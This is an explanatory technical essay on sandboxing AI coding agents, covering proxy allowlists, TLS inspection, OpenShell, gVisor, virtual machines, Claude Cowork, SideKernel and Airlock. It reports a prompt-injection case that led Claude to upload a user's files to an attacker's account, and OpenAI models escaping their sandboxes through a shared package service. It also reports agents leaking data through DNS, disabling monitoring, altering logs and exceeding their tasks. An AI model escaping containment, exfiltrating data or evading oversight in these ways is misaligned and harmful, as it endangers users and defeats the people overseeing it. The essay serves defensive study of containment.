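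The address check in step 3 is necessary because the allowlist contains domain names, and whoever controls a domain's DNS records decides which address its name points to. Without the check, an allowed name could point to a database on the developer's laptop, or to the special address where a cloud machine can fetch its own settings and often temporary credentials. Such services tend to trust requests from the local machine, where the proxy runs, so the proxy would become a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of a sandboxed process that lacks it. Anthropic's proxy lacked this check until version 2.1.284 of Claude Code.

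This is a gap between a name and the object it refers to, like the ones Commey found in file handling. The proxy closes it by doing its own lookup of the name and checking the resulting address before connecting. A direct request to a numerical address needs no lookup, so only the allowlist and the user's permission settings apply to it.

A developer can allow a local address in Claude Code by adding it to the list. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents in sandboxes, is stricter. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, no setting can permit connections to the machine's loopback addresses or to the range that includes the cloud settings service. A policy can allow other private addresses, such as those of a company's internal servers, by including the server's exact name.

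Even if the sandbox blocks connections, it also has to stop the process from making DNS lookups directly. A lookup sends a message to outside computers, and the process chooses the name being looked up, so it could use that name to send out small amounts of data.

### How much of a request the proxy can check

The more of a request the proxy can read, the more finely its rules can distinguish one request from another.

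| What the proxy reads | Example of a rule | Requests the rule can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Allow port 443 at one address | Requests to different sites hosted at that address |
| Host name and port | Allow `github.com` on port 443 | Downloading the project and uploading a file to a stranger's account |
| HTTP method and path | Allow `GET` for anything under `/acme/app` | Requests that differ only in their contents or in the account they use |
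| Contents of the request | Allow one named query | The same query made for different purposes |

HTTP is the protocol that web browsers and most online services use. Each HTTP request has a method, which is the kind of request (`GET` to retrieve data, `POST` usually to send it), and a path, which identifies an item on the server.

By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the host name and port. Nearly all web traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. Once the proxy has opened the connection, the client and server set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy relays data it can't read. That data includes the request's method and path, so the proxy can't tell a download from an upload except perhaps by its size.

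The proxy also relies on the host name the client gives it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list. It also warns about broad entries such as `github.com`. Anyone can open an account there, so code that is allowed to reach the site may also be able to send files to a stranger's account.

#### Why the proxy has to decrypt

To check the method and path, the proxy has to read inside the encryption, which TLS is designed to prevent. A client accepts a server only if the server presents a certificate for its host name, signed by an authority that the client trusts. The proxy has no such certificate for `github.com`. The sandbox's designers solve this by creating a new certificate authority and making the programs inside the sandbox trust it. The proxy then works as follows:

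1. When a client asks for `github.com`, the proxy creates a certificate for that name and signs it with the sandbox's own authority.
2. The client accepts the certificate and sets up encryption with the proxy, as if the proxy were GitHub.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the proxy sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

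OpenShell decrypts traffic at its proxy by default, using a new certificate authority for each sandbox. Every password and document therefore passes through the proxy in readable form, so a flaw in the proxy exposes much more than it would if the traffic stayed encrypted. Decryption also fails with services that require a client certificate. An operator can turn decryption off for those services, but then loses every check that depends on it.

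Even after decrypting traffic, OpenShell's proxy allows any method and path for a web service that the policy lists without request rules. It first checks that the host named inside the request matches the one it is connecting to, which addresses Anthropic's first warning. With request rules, the proxy can allow reads and block writes through the same service. Some services use GraphQL, a query language in which reading and deleting can share one method and path. For these, OpenShell examines the operation named in the request body.

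When an operator adds request rules, OpenShell applies them in audit mode by default, which logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends using this mode to test rules before enforcing them, but a policy that appears to forbid deletions won't prevent any until someone changes the mode.

Even a properly enforced read-only rule lets some data out, because the process writes the text of every `GET` request it sends to the server. The rule therefore protects the server's data from changes better than it protects the developer's secrets from disclosure.

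### OpenShell's broker and supervisor

OpenShell divides enforcement between two programs. The broker, a small program inside the sandbox, starts the agent and intercepts its network calls. The supervisor runs outside the sandbox and decides which calls to allow. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox alongside the agent it restricted. Moving it out makes the tamperproof requirement easier to meet, because code that takes over the sandbox no longer shares an environment with the supervisor.

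NVIDIA's *Architecture* and Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how a network request travels through the current system:

1. A program in the sandbox tries to open a TCP connection or look up a name. A seccomp filter intercepts the call and passes it to the broker.
2. The broker finds out from the operating system's records which program made the call. It doesn't rely on what the program reports about itself.
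3. The broker forwards the request to the supervisor over an authenticated channel.
4. The supervisor checks the destination, port and calling program against the policy. If the request is allowed and needs a password or access token, the supervisor adds it.
5. The supervisor opens the real connection and relays the data.

Because the broker intercepts the system call, programs don't need to read proxy variables. A database driver that fails in Claude Code's sandbox can work in OpenShell if the policy lists the database server. Sandlock's supervisor also makes connections for a process, but OpenShell puts the supervisor behind a further barrier.

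That barrier surrounds the whole sandbox, and its form depends on the system underneath. With Docker, the sandbox's container has no networking and communicates with the supervisor through a private socket. A virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel) gets no network device. On Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, the barrier is a network rule that permits only the connection to the supervisor. Some Kubernetes installations accept such rules without enforcing them, so NVIDIA tells operators to check that theirs enforces them.

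If the agent's code took control of the broker, it could presumably misreport to the supervisor which program is calling, so rules that depend on the program would stop working. It still couldn't connect to a server that the policy doesn't let any program reach, because the only route out leads to the supervisor. Under Docker, however, the sandbox and the supervisor normally share a kernel, and a kernel flaw could expose both. Airlock, a research version of OpenShell, keeps them apart even if there is such a flaw.

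OpenShell doesn't start the agent until the supervisor has confirmed that the barriers are in place, whereas Claude Code by default falls back to running commands unsandboxed. If the supervisor later disconnects, the broker's side freezes the agent, and the system shuts it down if the connection doesn't return in time.

#### Rules for particular programs

Every OpenShell network rule must list the programs that may use it, so an operator can let `git` reach the company's code server without giving the same access to a script the agent has written. When a listed program first makes a request, OpenShell computes a short value, called a hash, from the contents of the program's file and records it. If the file later changes, the hash no longer matches and OpenShell refuses the connection, so the agent can't replace `git` with its own program and keep the access.

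The rules are less useful for programs that can do almost anything. If the policy lists the Python interpreter, for example, that entry covers every Python script the agent writes. A rule can also apply to a program's descendant processes, so permission for a command shell could extend to everything started from it.

According to NVIDIA, operators can change network rules while the agent is running, but file rules are fixed when the sandbox is created. A permission can therefore end when the step that needed it ends, but somebody can also widen network access in the middle of a task.

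#### Credentials the agent never holds

OpenShell masks credentials much as Claude Code can. The agent holds a placeholder, and the supervisor puts the real value into requests to approved destinations. The supervisor can do this only in traffic it can read, which is another reason to decrypt connections.

This protects the credential, but the agent can still use it. If the real token permits deleting a project and no request rule forbids it, the agent can delete the project with the placeholder. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised services from Airlock's guarantees. They also note that a service may accidentally send the real credential back into the sandbox, for instance by repeating the request it received.

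### Data that left through an approved domain

Anthropic found a serious gap in the host-name rules for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen on their computer. Its allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`, the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork can't work without it.

An outside researcher or group reported this case to Anthropic. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies an account to the service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

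The sandbox worked as configured, since Claude was allowed to read the files and the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives the sandbox access to every function the domain offers. In this case, allowing the sandbox to reach the domain also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account.

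The mistake is easier to see in set notation. Let *D* be the allowed domains, *F*(*d*) the functions that domain *d* offers, and *K* the set of account keys available to the process. The allowlist permits every pair in

{(*f*, *k*) : *f* ∈ *F*(*d*) for some *d* ∈ *D*, and *k* ∈ *K*}.

The designers chose *D*, but *F* depends on the service and may grow whenever the service's owner adds a feature. *K* can grow too, because anyone who can put a file in the user's folder can add a key.

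#### Why the session's token repaired the fault

A rule on methods and paths might not have helped. Anthropic could have blocked the upload function with such a rule if Cowork never needed it. Otherwise, uploads to the user's account and the attacker's would have had the same method and path and differed only in the key.

Anthropic's fix therefore checks the key. Each virtual machine receives its own session token, and a new proxy decrypts requests to `api.anthropic.com` and passes only those that carry this token. This reduces *K* to a single element for that domain, so the same upload with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere, since they would provide another way to use the server as a deputy.

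OpenShell's placeholders wouldn't necessarily have stopped this upload, because they keep the user's credential away from the agent, but the attacker supplied a different one. To prevent the upload, a proxy has to reject any other credential as well as supply the user's.

Anthropic put the check in a new proxy inside the virtual machine, rather than on its servers, because the servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. That doesn't explain why the proxy isn't on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with a proxy inside it. The fix is therefore convincing against the reported attack, in which Claude only followed instructions, but probably weaker against an attacker who controls the virtual machine's kernel.

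Anthropic also concludes that custom components are often the weakest. Its virtual machines and system call filters had been dependable, but its own allowlist proxy failed. This is a fair warning about where to look for weaknesses, although the proxy applied its rule correctly. The rule was too coarse for the service it covered, and a widely used proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through.

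### Agents that share a service

Allowlists often include internal services too. A sandbox with no internet access may still be able to reach a package service, which downloads software from public sources and passes it on for agents to install.

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sandboxes failed at a shared package service that the models were allowed to reach.

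OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company is introducing more isolated sandboxes for work that runs model-written or other untrusted code. The company has also built more controls to separate high-risk work from the internet, designed so that compromising one sandbox or supporting service isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It is investing in automated tests in which its own models simulate attacks on these boundaries.

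OpenAI had also stopped training new models for two weeks with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. During the pause it strengthened its research environments and tested them with simulated attacks, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main security document.

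These announcements explain what the controls are for but give no results showing how well they work. Soon afterwards, in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). It seems that at least one environment still had a way out through DNS lookups.

#### Green's argument about shared services

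Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, stresses that the package service was the agents' only permitted way out and that they also used it to exchange messages and divide up work. On this account, agents in separate sandboxes are still connected through any service they share.

The point doesn't depend on any flaw in the service. Let *W*ᵢ be everything that agent *i* can change, and *R*ⱼ everything that agent *j* can read. Agent *i* can leave a message for agent *j* whenever

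*W*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ ≠ ∅.

Each agent's policy can be sensible on its own and still meet this condition. An engineer who checks one sandbox at a time would miss the connection, which appears only when someone compares the policies. Removing everything that one agent can write and another can read would close the direct route, but agents might still signal through a covert channel, such as the timing of a service's replies.

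The connection between agents makes each one more dangerous, because if one finds a weakness, the others can use it without finding it themselves. An estimate of what a single contained agent could do would then be too low for a connected group.

#### Whether it was an ordinary design fault

The incident can also look like a familiar engineering failure. The security company Rapid7 argues that package services, build systems and test infrastructure become part of the security boundary when they stand between a capable agent and the internet. It recommends conventional measures, including dividing networks, narrowly limiting credentials and monitoring running systems. In reference monitor terms, the package service was part of the trusted computing base, and it was too large and too exposed for that role.

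Much of the record supports this view, as it shows mistakes that aren't specific to AI. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May and that the monitoring it used elsewhere wasn't running on these tests. Green also criticises the company for rebuilding the service in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, and it says the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. The earlier tests had shown only that nobody had broken out yet, a limitation Anderson warned about in 1972. But conventional advice already assumes that components will have unknown flaws, and therefore calls for a second barrier behind each one. OpenAI's new rule about the takeover of a single service is such a barrier.

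"Ordinary design fault" seems right for the agents' route to the internet, which one failed component was enough to open. It explains the link between the agents less completely. Even with its flaws fixed, the package service would still be shared, and anything the agents could both write and read there would still connect them. Separate copies of the service or a strictly read-only one would help. Neither idea is new, but engineers have to apply one of them to every shared service, including log collectors and the enforcement layer itself. OpenShell, for example, normally gives each sandbox its own supervisor, but on Kubernetes an operator can choose a shared pool of supervisors that serves many sandboxes.

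## Enforcement outside the process's own operating system

Landlock, seccomp and namespaces work inside the kernel that the sandboxed process calls. If the process exploits a flaw to take over that kernel, it also controls the enforcement layer. A limit can survive this only if something outside the kernel enforces it. Several designs enforce limits from outside, and they differ in the interface they give the process, which components must work correctly, and which limits still hold once the process fully controls its own kernel.

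### What a shared kernel exposes

An ordinary container is a group of processes on the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) with private namespaces and fewer permitted system calls. These processes use the same kernel as everything else on the machine. According to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, containers therefore share the kernel's network code, file caches and memory allocator, so a bug in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet affects every container on the host. Stronger designs give each sandbox its own copy of this complicated code and leave only a simple interface to the host, such as reading and writing numbered disk blocks.

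A process that controls a shared kernel can read the developer's private key even if Landlock rules forbid it. Only barriers on other machines, such as a company firewall, can still restrict the process.

### gVisor, a kernel that runs as a program

gVisor is a program that acts as the kernel for the processes in a sandbox. When one of them asks to open a file, gVisor receives the system call and handles it with its own code. It calls the host's kernel only when it needs something from the machine, and then through a small set of calls. A flaw in some rarely used part of Linux is therefore usually out of reach, because gVisor never passes the process's call on.

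If a process took over gVisor, it would control a program on the host that can make only those few calls. To get further, it would need a flaw in the host kernel that those calls can trigger, or an overly broad permission granted to gVisor. The host kernel therefore stays in the trusted computing base, but much less of it is exposed. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research that found flaws in gVisor's own network code.

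Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product, claude.ai, in gVisor containers on its own servers. Each session gets a temporary file system and cannot reach the user's computer. Anthropic's service for hosted agents also uses gVisor. Pluto Security, a company that examined the service in April 2026, found that processes in the sandbox run as root, the administrator account, without a seccomp filter. Root in the sandbox has administrator rights over gVisor's kernel, not over Anthropic's server. Pluto Security describes the arrangement as deliberate, with gVisor as the security boundary, but it removes one obstacle to exploiting a flaw in gVisor.

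### Virtual machines

A virtual machine gives the process its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, with help from the processor. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, a virtual machine virtualises the hardware, whereas a container virtualises the kernel's tables of names.

Memory is the clearest example of a limit that survives the loss of the guest kernel. On an ordinary computer, the kernel maintains tables that translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. In a virtual machine, the processor translates twice. If *g* is the guest kernel's translation and *h* is the hypervisor's, an address *a* leads to the physical location

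*h*(*g*(*a*)).

A process that controls the guest kernel can set *g* to anything, but the resulting address is still in the range of *h*, which is the memory the hypervisor has assigned to this virtual machine. The process therefore can't reach the host's memory by changing *g*, provided that the hypervisor has set up *h* correctly and the processor applies it.

Disks and networks work differently. The guest kernel writes a request into memory that it shares with the host, then signals a program there, which does the work. This program has to read data that a hostile guest kernel may have written, so a bug in it could let an attacker out. (Researchers have proved isolation properties for a few hypervisors, but most products don't use those.)

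One way to reduce the risk is to offer the guest fewer devices. MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines with a minimal Linux kernel, and Firecracker is the best-known program for running them. According to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, its services for running customers' code, and E2B and Vercel use it to host sandboxes for agents.

Docker containers share the host's kernel, but Docker Sandboxes, a newer product, runs each coding agent in a microVM. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists the hypervisor as one of five barriers, with others for the network, the working folder and credentials. Outgoing traffic passes through the host, which refuses destinations by default. Because the host enforces the network rules, an agent can't remove them by taking over its guest kernel.

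Docker Sandboxes can also let processes in the guest use the developer's login key without copying it there. It does this by forwarding a connection to the SSH agent, a program on the host that holds such keys and signs login requests with them. Processes in the guest can request signatures but can't read the key. While the connection is open, they can still use the key to log in to any of the company's servers that the network rules let them reach.

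### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork was built around a virtual machine on the user's own computer. Many of its users can't read shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on users approving each command. Apple's virtualisation software runs the virtual machine on a Mac, and Microsoft's runs it on Windows.

Anthropic described the design in May 2026. The guest, a virtual machine, has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. It receives the user's chosen folder and the `.claude` configuration folder from the host, and nothing else on the computer is meant to be visible to it. A folder can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords. The guest gets only its session token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting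 the user's login.

#### Two mechanisms outside the guest

The virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic says that two of them operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained root access in the guest. These two appear to be the hypervisor boundary and vsock, a socket channel between guest and host, because Anthropic says that this pair protects the user's folder. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal. They presumably include the network filtering, system call restrictions and separation between sessions that Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* attributes to the virtual machine.

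In July 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported that researchers had found the file share on Macs to be much wider than the chosen folder, so the folder limit failed once they controlled the guest kernel. If the host shares its whole disk and relies on the guest to show only one folder, anyone who controls the guest kernel can bypass the limit. For the limit to hold even then, the program on the host side has to refuse every path outside the folder.

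#### What moved out of the virtual machine

At first the agent's control program also ran inside the guest. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the control program to the host and kept code execution in the guest. It also moved out local tool servers, programs that give the agent extra functions, because they were hard to audit inside the guest and some needed to reach databases on the host.

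Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines any code that Claude runs. That seems right for shell commands, but Cowork's built-in file tools now run on the host, where the application's own permission rules, rather than the hypervisor, limit them. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers the version for US government agencies, adds that connectors to outside services also run on the host and don't follow the sandbox's network allowlist. The connectors' access tokens also stay on the host, in encrypted storage.

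By October 2026, Cowork sessions ran on Anthropic's servers by default, and the local virtual machine remained only for existing desktop installations. In the cloud version, according to Anthropic, all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that is outside the sandbox and can't be reconfigured from inside it. The network limit should therefore hold even if an agent controls the sandbox's kernel. Connector tokens never enter the sandbox, and any other tokens that do enter expire within hours. The tradeoff is that Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens.

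#### Why security teams couldn't see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single hypervisor process. The programs inside run under a separate kernel, so the barrier that isolates the agent from the host also prevents the security software from monitoring them.

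Anthropic offered logs that administrators could collect afterwards, and acknowledged that these are not the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* said that Cowork's activity was missing from audit logs and from the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use. Anthropic says the Compliance API included this activity by October. Endpoint software still can't see inside the virtual machine, and cloud sessions don't run on the customer's computers. The logs help administrators review ordinary use, but they are a poorer substitute for live monitoring during an attack, because they depend on Anthropic's software to report what happened.

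### SideKernel and the people who don't use a sandbox

These barriers protect only the developers who use them. Dimitrios Prasakis of Georgia Tech surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) currently ran their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never used one. Among the 35, 21 said they had never considered using a sandbox, and nine said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort.

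The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's own forums, and a third worked in security, so Prasakis expects real adoption to be lower. But the survey may also have undercounted sandbox use among its respondents. Seven of the 35 said that their coding agent's built-in sandbox was enough, and some of them may have been using it. Counting all seven would bring the total to 33 of 68, just under half. The survey is too small and informal to settle the figure, but most users probably don't have a sandbox on, since Claude Code's is off by default.

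The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most about setting up their tools again, getting networking to work, and sharing files with the host. Prasakis built SideKernel, published in October 2026, around those complaints. It is a microVM for running Claude Code on a Mac, with these main features:

- The current folder appears in the guest automatically, with permission to read and write. To get any other file, the agent has to ask, and the user approves the request on the host.
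- A proxy on the host adds Claude's login credentials to requests. The guest holds them only briefly, if the user logs in there for the first time.
- When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac. Prasakis accepts the risk that a hostile agent could offer the user a malicious service this way.
- A switch cuts off outgoing traffic except to `api.anthropic.com`, and turning the traffic back on needs the user's approval.

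That exception allows the same domain through which files left Cowork. A similar upload might work here unless SideKernel's proxy also rejects other people's account keys.

Prasakis compared the convenience of SideKernel and four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tasks, such as pasting an image into the agent's session or keeping installed packages after a restart. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in feature for the task.

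| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, each | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis wrote SideKernel, designed the tests and ran them, so its high score is not very surprising. It lacks two networking features that matter for preventing data leaks, a list of permitted destinations and a record of the sites the agent has looked up. The tests didn't measure speed or include escape attempts, and SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review. The scores suggest that a virtual machine can be nearly as convenient as running an agent directly on a Mac, but the guest runs Linux, so it can't test native Mac applications.

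### Airlock

Abdollahi and colleagues cite evidence that agents have escaped both containers and virtual machines through misconfiguration and software bugs. They add that some agents hid their actions by disabling monitoring and altering logs. In Airlock, their design from November 2026, they therefore assume that the agent already has full control of its own kernel and that the host may be helping it.

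An ordinary virtual machine has no defence against its host, because the hypervisor can read all its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) keep the host from reading or changing the machine's private memory. The host still supplies the machine's memory and decides when it runs.

Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines. A single confidential virtual machine would protect both from the host, but an agent that took over its kernel could then take over the supervisor. The workload machine runs the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker. The Airlock machine runs OpenShell's supervisor and holds the policies and credentials. The workload machine has no usable network card or disk of its own, only a socket device and a file device. The Airlock machine operates both devices through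 a region of memory that nothing else can access.

To create this region, each machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its starting software. If the policies agree, the firmware gives only those two machines access to the region. It also removes any memory that the workload machine shares with the host and blocks new sharing. Nobody can change the policies once the firmware has accepted them.

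#### The path of a network request

Suppose the agent wants to send a request to its company's code server:

1. The broker intercepts the agent's attempt to connect, as in ordinary OpenShell, and sends it through the socket device.
2. The workload kernel puts the message in the shared memory and asks the firmware to notify the other machine. The firmware does this directly, without involving the host.
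3. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method against the policy.
4. If the policy allows a new HTTPS connection, the Airlock machine first records it in a log on a remote server and waits for confirmation.
5. The Airlock machine opens the connection through its own network card. It adds the real credential and relays the data.

An agent that controls the workload kernel can bypass the broker or forge its messages. It still cannot reach any new destinations, because only the supervisor can open outside connections, and the supervisor treats every message as untrusted.

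#### The path of a file request

The workload machine's whole file system comes from the Airlock machine. If a process tries to open the developer's private key, the workload kernel sends the request through the file device. A program in the Airlock machine looks up the path in the folder it shares, and doesn't follow links out of that folder. A policy engine then decides whether to allow the request. No request can reach a key outside the folder, and the process can read a key inside it only if a rule allows it.

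The rules depend on which user account made the request, and the engine learns this from the workload kernel. An agent that controls the kernel could therefore name any account. If *A*(*u*) is the set of file operations that the engine allows for account *u*, the agent could presumably perform anything in

⋃ᵤ *A*(*u*).

As Abdollahi and colleagues state, the policy still holds after a kernel takeover, but the attacker then has the combined rights of all the accounts, including the workload machine's administrator. An operator who wants to protect a file from a compromised kernel has to deny every account access to it or keep it out of the folder.

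#### Guarantees and the audit log

Abdollahi and colleagues state four guarantees, which hold even if the agent controls the workload kernel:

- **Policy:** File and network requests remain subject to the Airlock machine's rules.
- **Credentials:** The agent can't read credentials held in the Airlock machine, which uses them only in requests the policy approves.
- **Communication:** The host can't read or alter the data passing between the two machines, or pretend to be one of them.
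- **Audit:** The agent can't prevent or alter the log entries.

The audit guarantee is stronger than the others because old log entries survive even if an attacker takes over the Airlock machine. Each record *r*ₙ contains a hash of the previous one, *H*(*r*ₙ₋₁), so a changed record no longer matches the hash stored in the next. An attacker who controls the machine could recompute the whole chain, so Airlock also sends the records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but doesn't change or remove old ones.

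By default, Airlock sends log entries every two seconds, so an attacker could erase the last few seconds of records of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS lookups. Airlock holds each new HTTPS connection until it has been logged. The log combines reads and writes into one record per open file, and it doesn't cover what the agent computes inside its own machine.

#### Assumptions and exclusions

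The guarantees depend on the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including its kernel, supervisor and policy engines. These components must process hostile input correctly, and the user must choose suitable policies. Before relying on the setup, someone can check a signed report of the software each machine started with, but the report doesn't show whether anyone has compromised that software since.

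Airlock added only 629 lines to the firmware, but the Airlock machine runs a full Linux kernel, which is far too large for people to verify, as Anderson requires. For speed, that kernel by default handles the socket device's traffic itself, so it reads data that a hostile workload kernel can write. The agent faces a much narrower interface than a shared kernel's, but a bug in the code behind that interface could still compromise the supervisor.

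Airlock's guarantees exclude physical attacks, hardware flaws, denial of service and misuse of services that the policy allows. They also exclude stored data unless the operator adds separate disk protection. Some covert channels remain, which are ways of passing information through something not meant to carry it. For example, the workload machine still contacts the host when it reads certain device settings, and a cooperating host could read a message in the timing of these contacts. Completely hiding the notifications between the machines will require a newer interrupt controller than the prototype has.

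#### Measured costs

No commercial processor with the required Arm features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a small development board that imitates those features in software. The baseline in the table runs the agent and supervisor together in one confidential virtual machine, so the results show the overhead of separating the two and exclude any overhead from moving an agent from an ordinary laptop into a confidential machine.

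| Measurement | One machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 0.0353 ms | 0.0309 ms |
| Round trip of a 256 KB message | 0.172 ms | 0.375 ms |
| Socket throughput | Baseline | 51–70% lower |
| Large direct reads from disk | Baseline | Throughput 3–6% lower |
| Small direct writes to disk | Baseline | Throughput 13% lower, latency 14% higher |
| Small writes, each confirmed as saved | Baseline | Throughput 35% lower, latency 2.5 times as high |
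| Local processing time per agent task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Total time per agent task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |

Short messages are slightly faster with Airlock, partly because the firmware delivers notifications quickly. A notification and its reply take 0.0099 milliseconds through the firmware, compared with 0.0385 when the host passes them on. Bulk transfers are much slower, but even the lowest throughput measured, 4.1 gigabits per second, is faster than most internet connections.

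The task times come from 12 tasks that the agent OpenClaw attempted six times in each setup. Local processing took a third longer with Airlock, but waiting for the language model took most of the time, so the total rose by only 7%. The 7% is approximate because the agent's number of steps varied between runs, and tasks that mainly used the disk even finished 4% sooner with Airlock. Turning on the remote log added about a quarter of a second to each new HTTPS connection and brought the average task to 95 seconds.

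These overheads seem small for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. The evaluation tested function and speed but not attempts to break out, so the security claims are based only on an analysis of the design.

### The designs compared

| Design | Interface the process faces | What has to work correctly | What still holds if the process controls its own kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
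| Shared kernel | The host kernel's system calls | The host kernel | Only barriers on other machines |
| gVisor | System calls that gVisor handles | gVisor, and the parts of the host kernel it uses | gVisor's own restriction to a few host calls |
| Virtual machine | A guest kernel with virtual devices | The processor, hypervisor and device programs on the host | Separate memory, and any file or network rules the host enforces |
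| Airlock | A guest kernel with one file device and one socket device | The processor, firmware and Airlock machine | File and network rules, credential protection and logging, even if the host is hostile |

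## Who sets the policy and who can grant exceptions

All these designs enforce whatever policy someone gives them, so a careless rule or exception can expose the developer's private key, just as a kernel flaw can.

Let *P* be the set of operations that the rules allow when a task starts, and *E* the set that someone or something could add during the task by granting exceptions. A sound enforcement layer guarantees only that the process stays within

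*P* ∪ *E*.

Whether it stays within *P* depends on the judgement of whoever grants the exceptions. If a developer can approve any command, *E* contains everything the developer's account can do, including reading the key.

### Default-deny and least privilege

When no rule covers an operation, a default-deny policy refuses it and a default-allow policy permits it. Claude Code's sandbox uses default-deny for writing and default-allow for reading.

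The choice between default-deny and default-allow matters most when somebody forgets a rule. The omission makes a task fail under default-deny, so somebody notices, whereas under default-allow it leaves a file readable and nothing draws attention to it. Default-deny also covers things that didn't exist when someone wrote the policy. In Codex, for example, administrators can list the permission profiles (named sets of file and network rules) that employees may choose. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex then refuses every unlisted profile, including any that future versions add.

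The usual standard for how much the rules should allow is least privilege, which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines as the minimum privilege an entity needs to complete its stated function.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to list

The developer of a PDF viewer knows what the program does and can list the files it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives two reasons why writing such a list is harder for agents. A language model can perform so many functions that it represents all possible programs at once. There is also no developer to write the policy, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know little about security. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that the necessary permissions can change as the work reveals new subgoals. For example, an agent fixing a failing test might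 discover that it needs to download a missing package from a server that the original policy didn't allow.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder made least privilege the ideal, with each task given only the permissions it needs. Organisations couldn't reset an employee's permissions for every task, so they settled for permissions by job role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents don't need this compromise, because their tasks arrive as text from which software can compute the permissions. If an agent never receives the credentials its task doesn't require, it can't misuse them, however capable it is.

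That is true of any credential the software withholds, but the software still has to choose the right ones to withhold. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that leading models that had to set permissions before a task on the AuthBench benchmark both left out access the task needed and granted access it didn't.

A task may not have one correct set of permissions. A set is minimal if it is enough for the task and no smaller part of it would be. Two minimal sets can each allow something the other doesn't, so neither is the lesser privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found such ties in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, affecting 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and 3.2% of Google's. Microsoft's risk scale often can't break the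 tie. For example, it gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 of the service's functions and one that reaches 355.

A list of permissions also can't express what the user wanted. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

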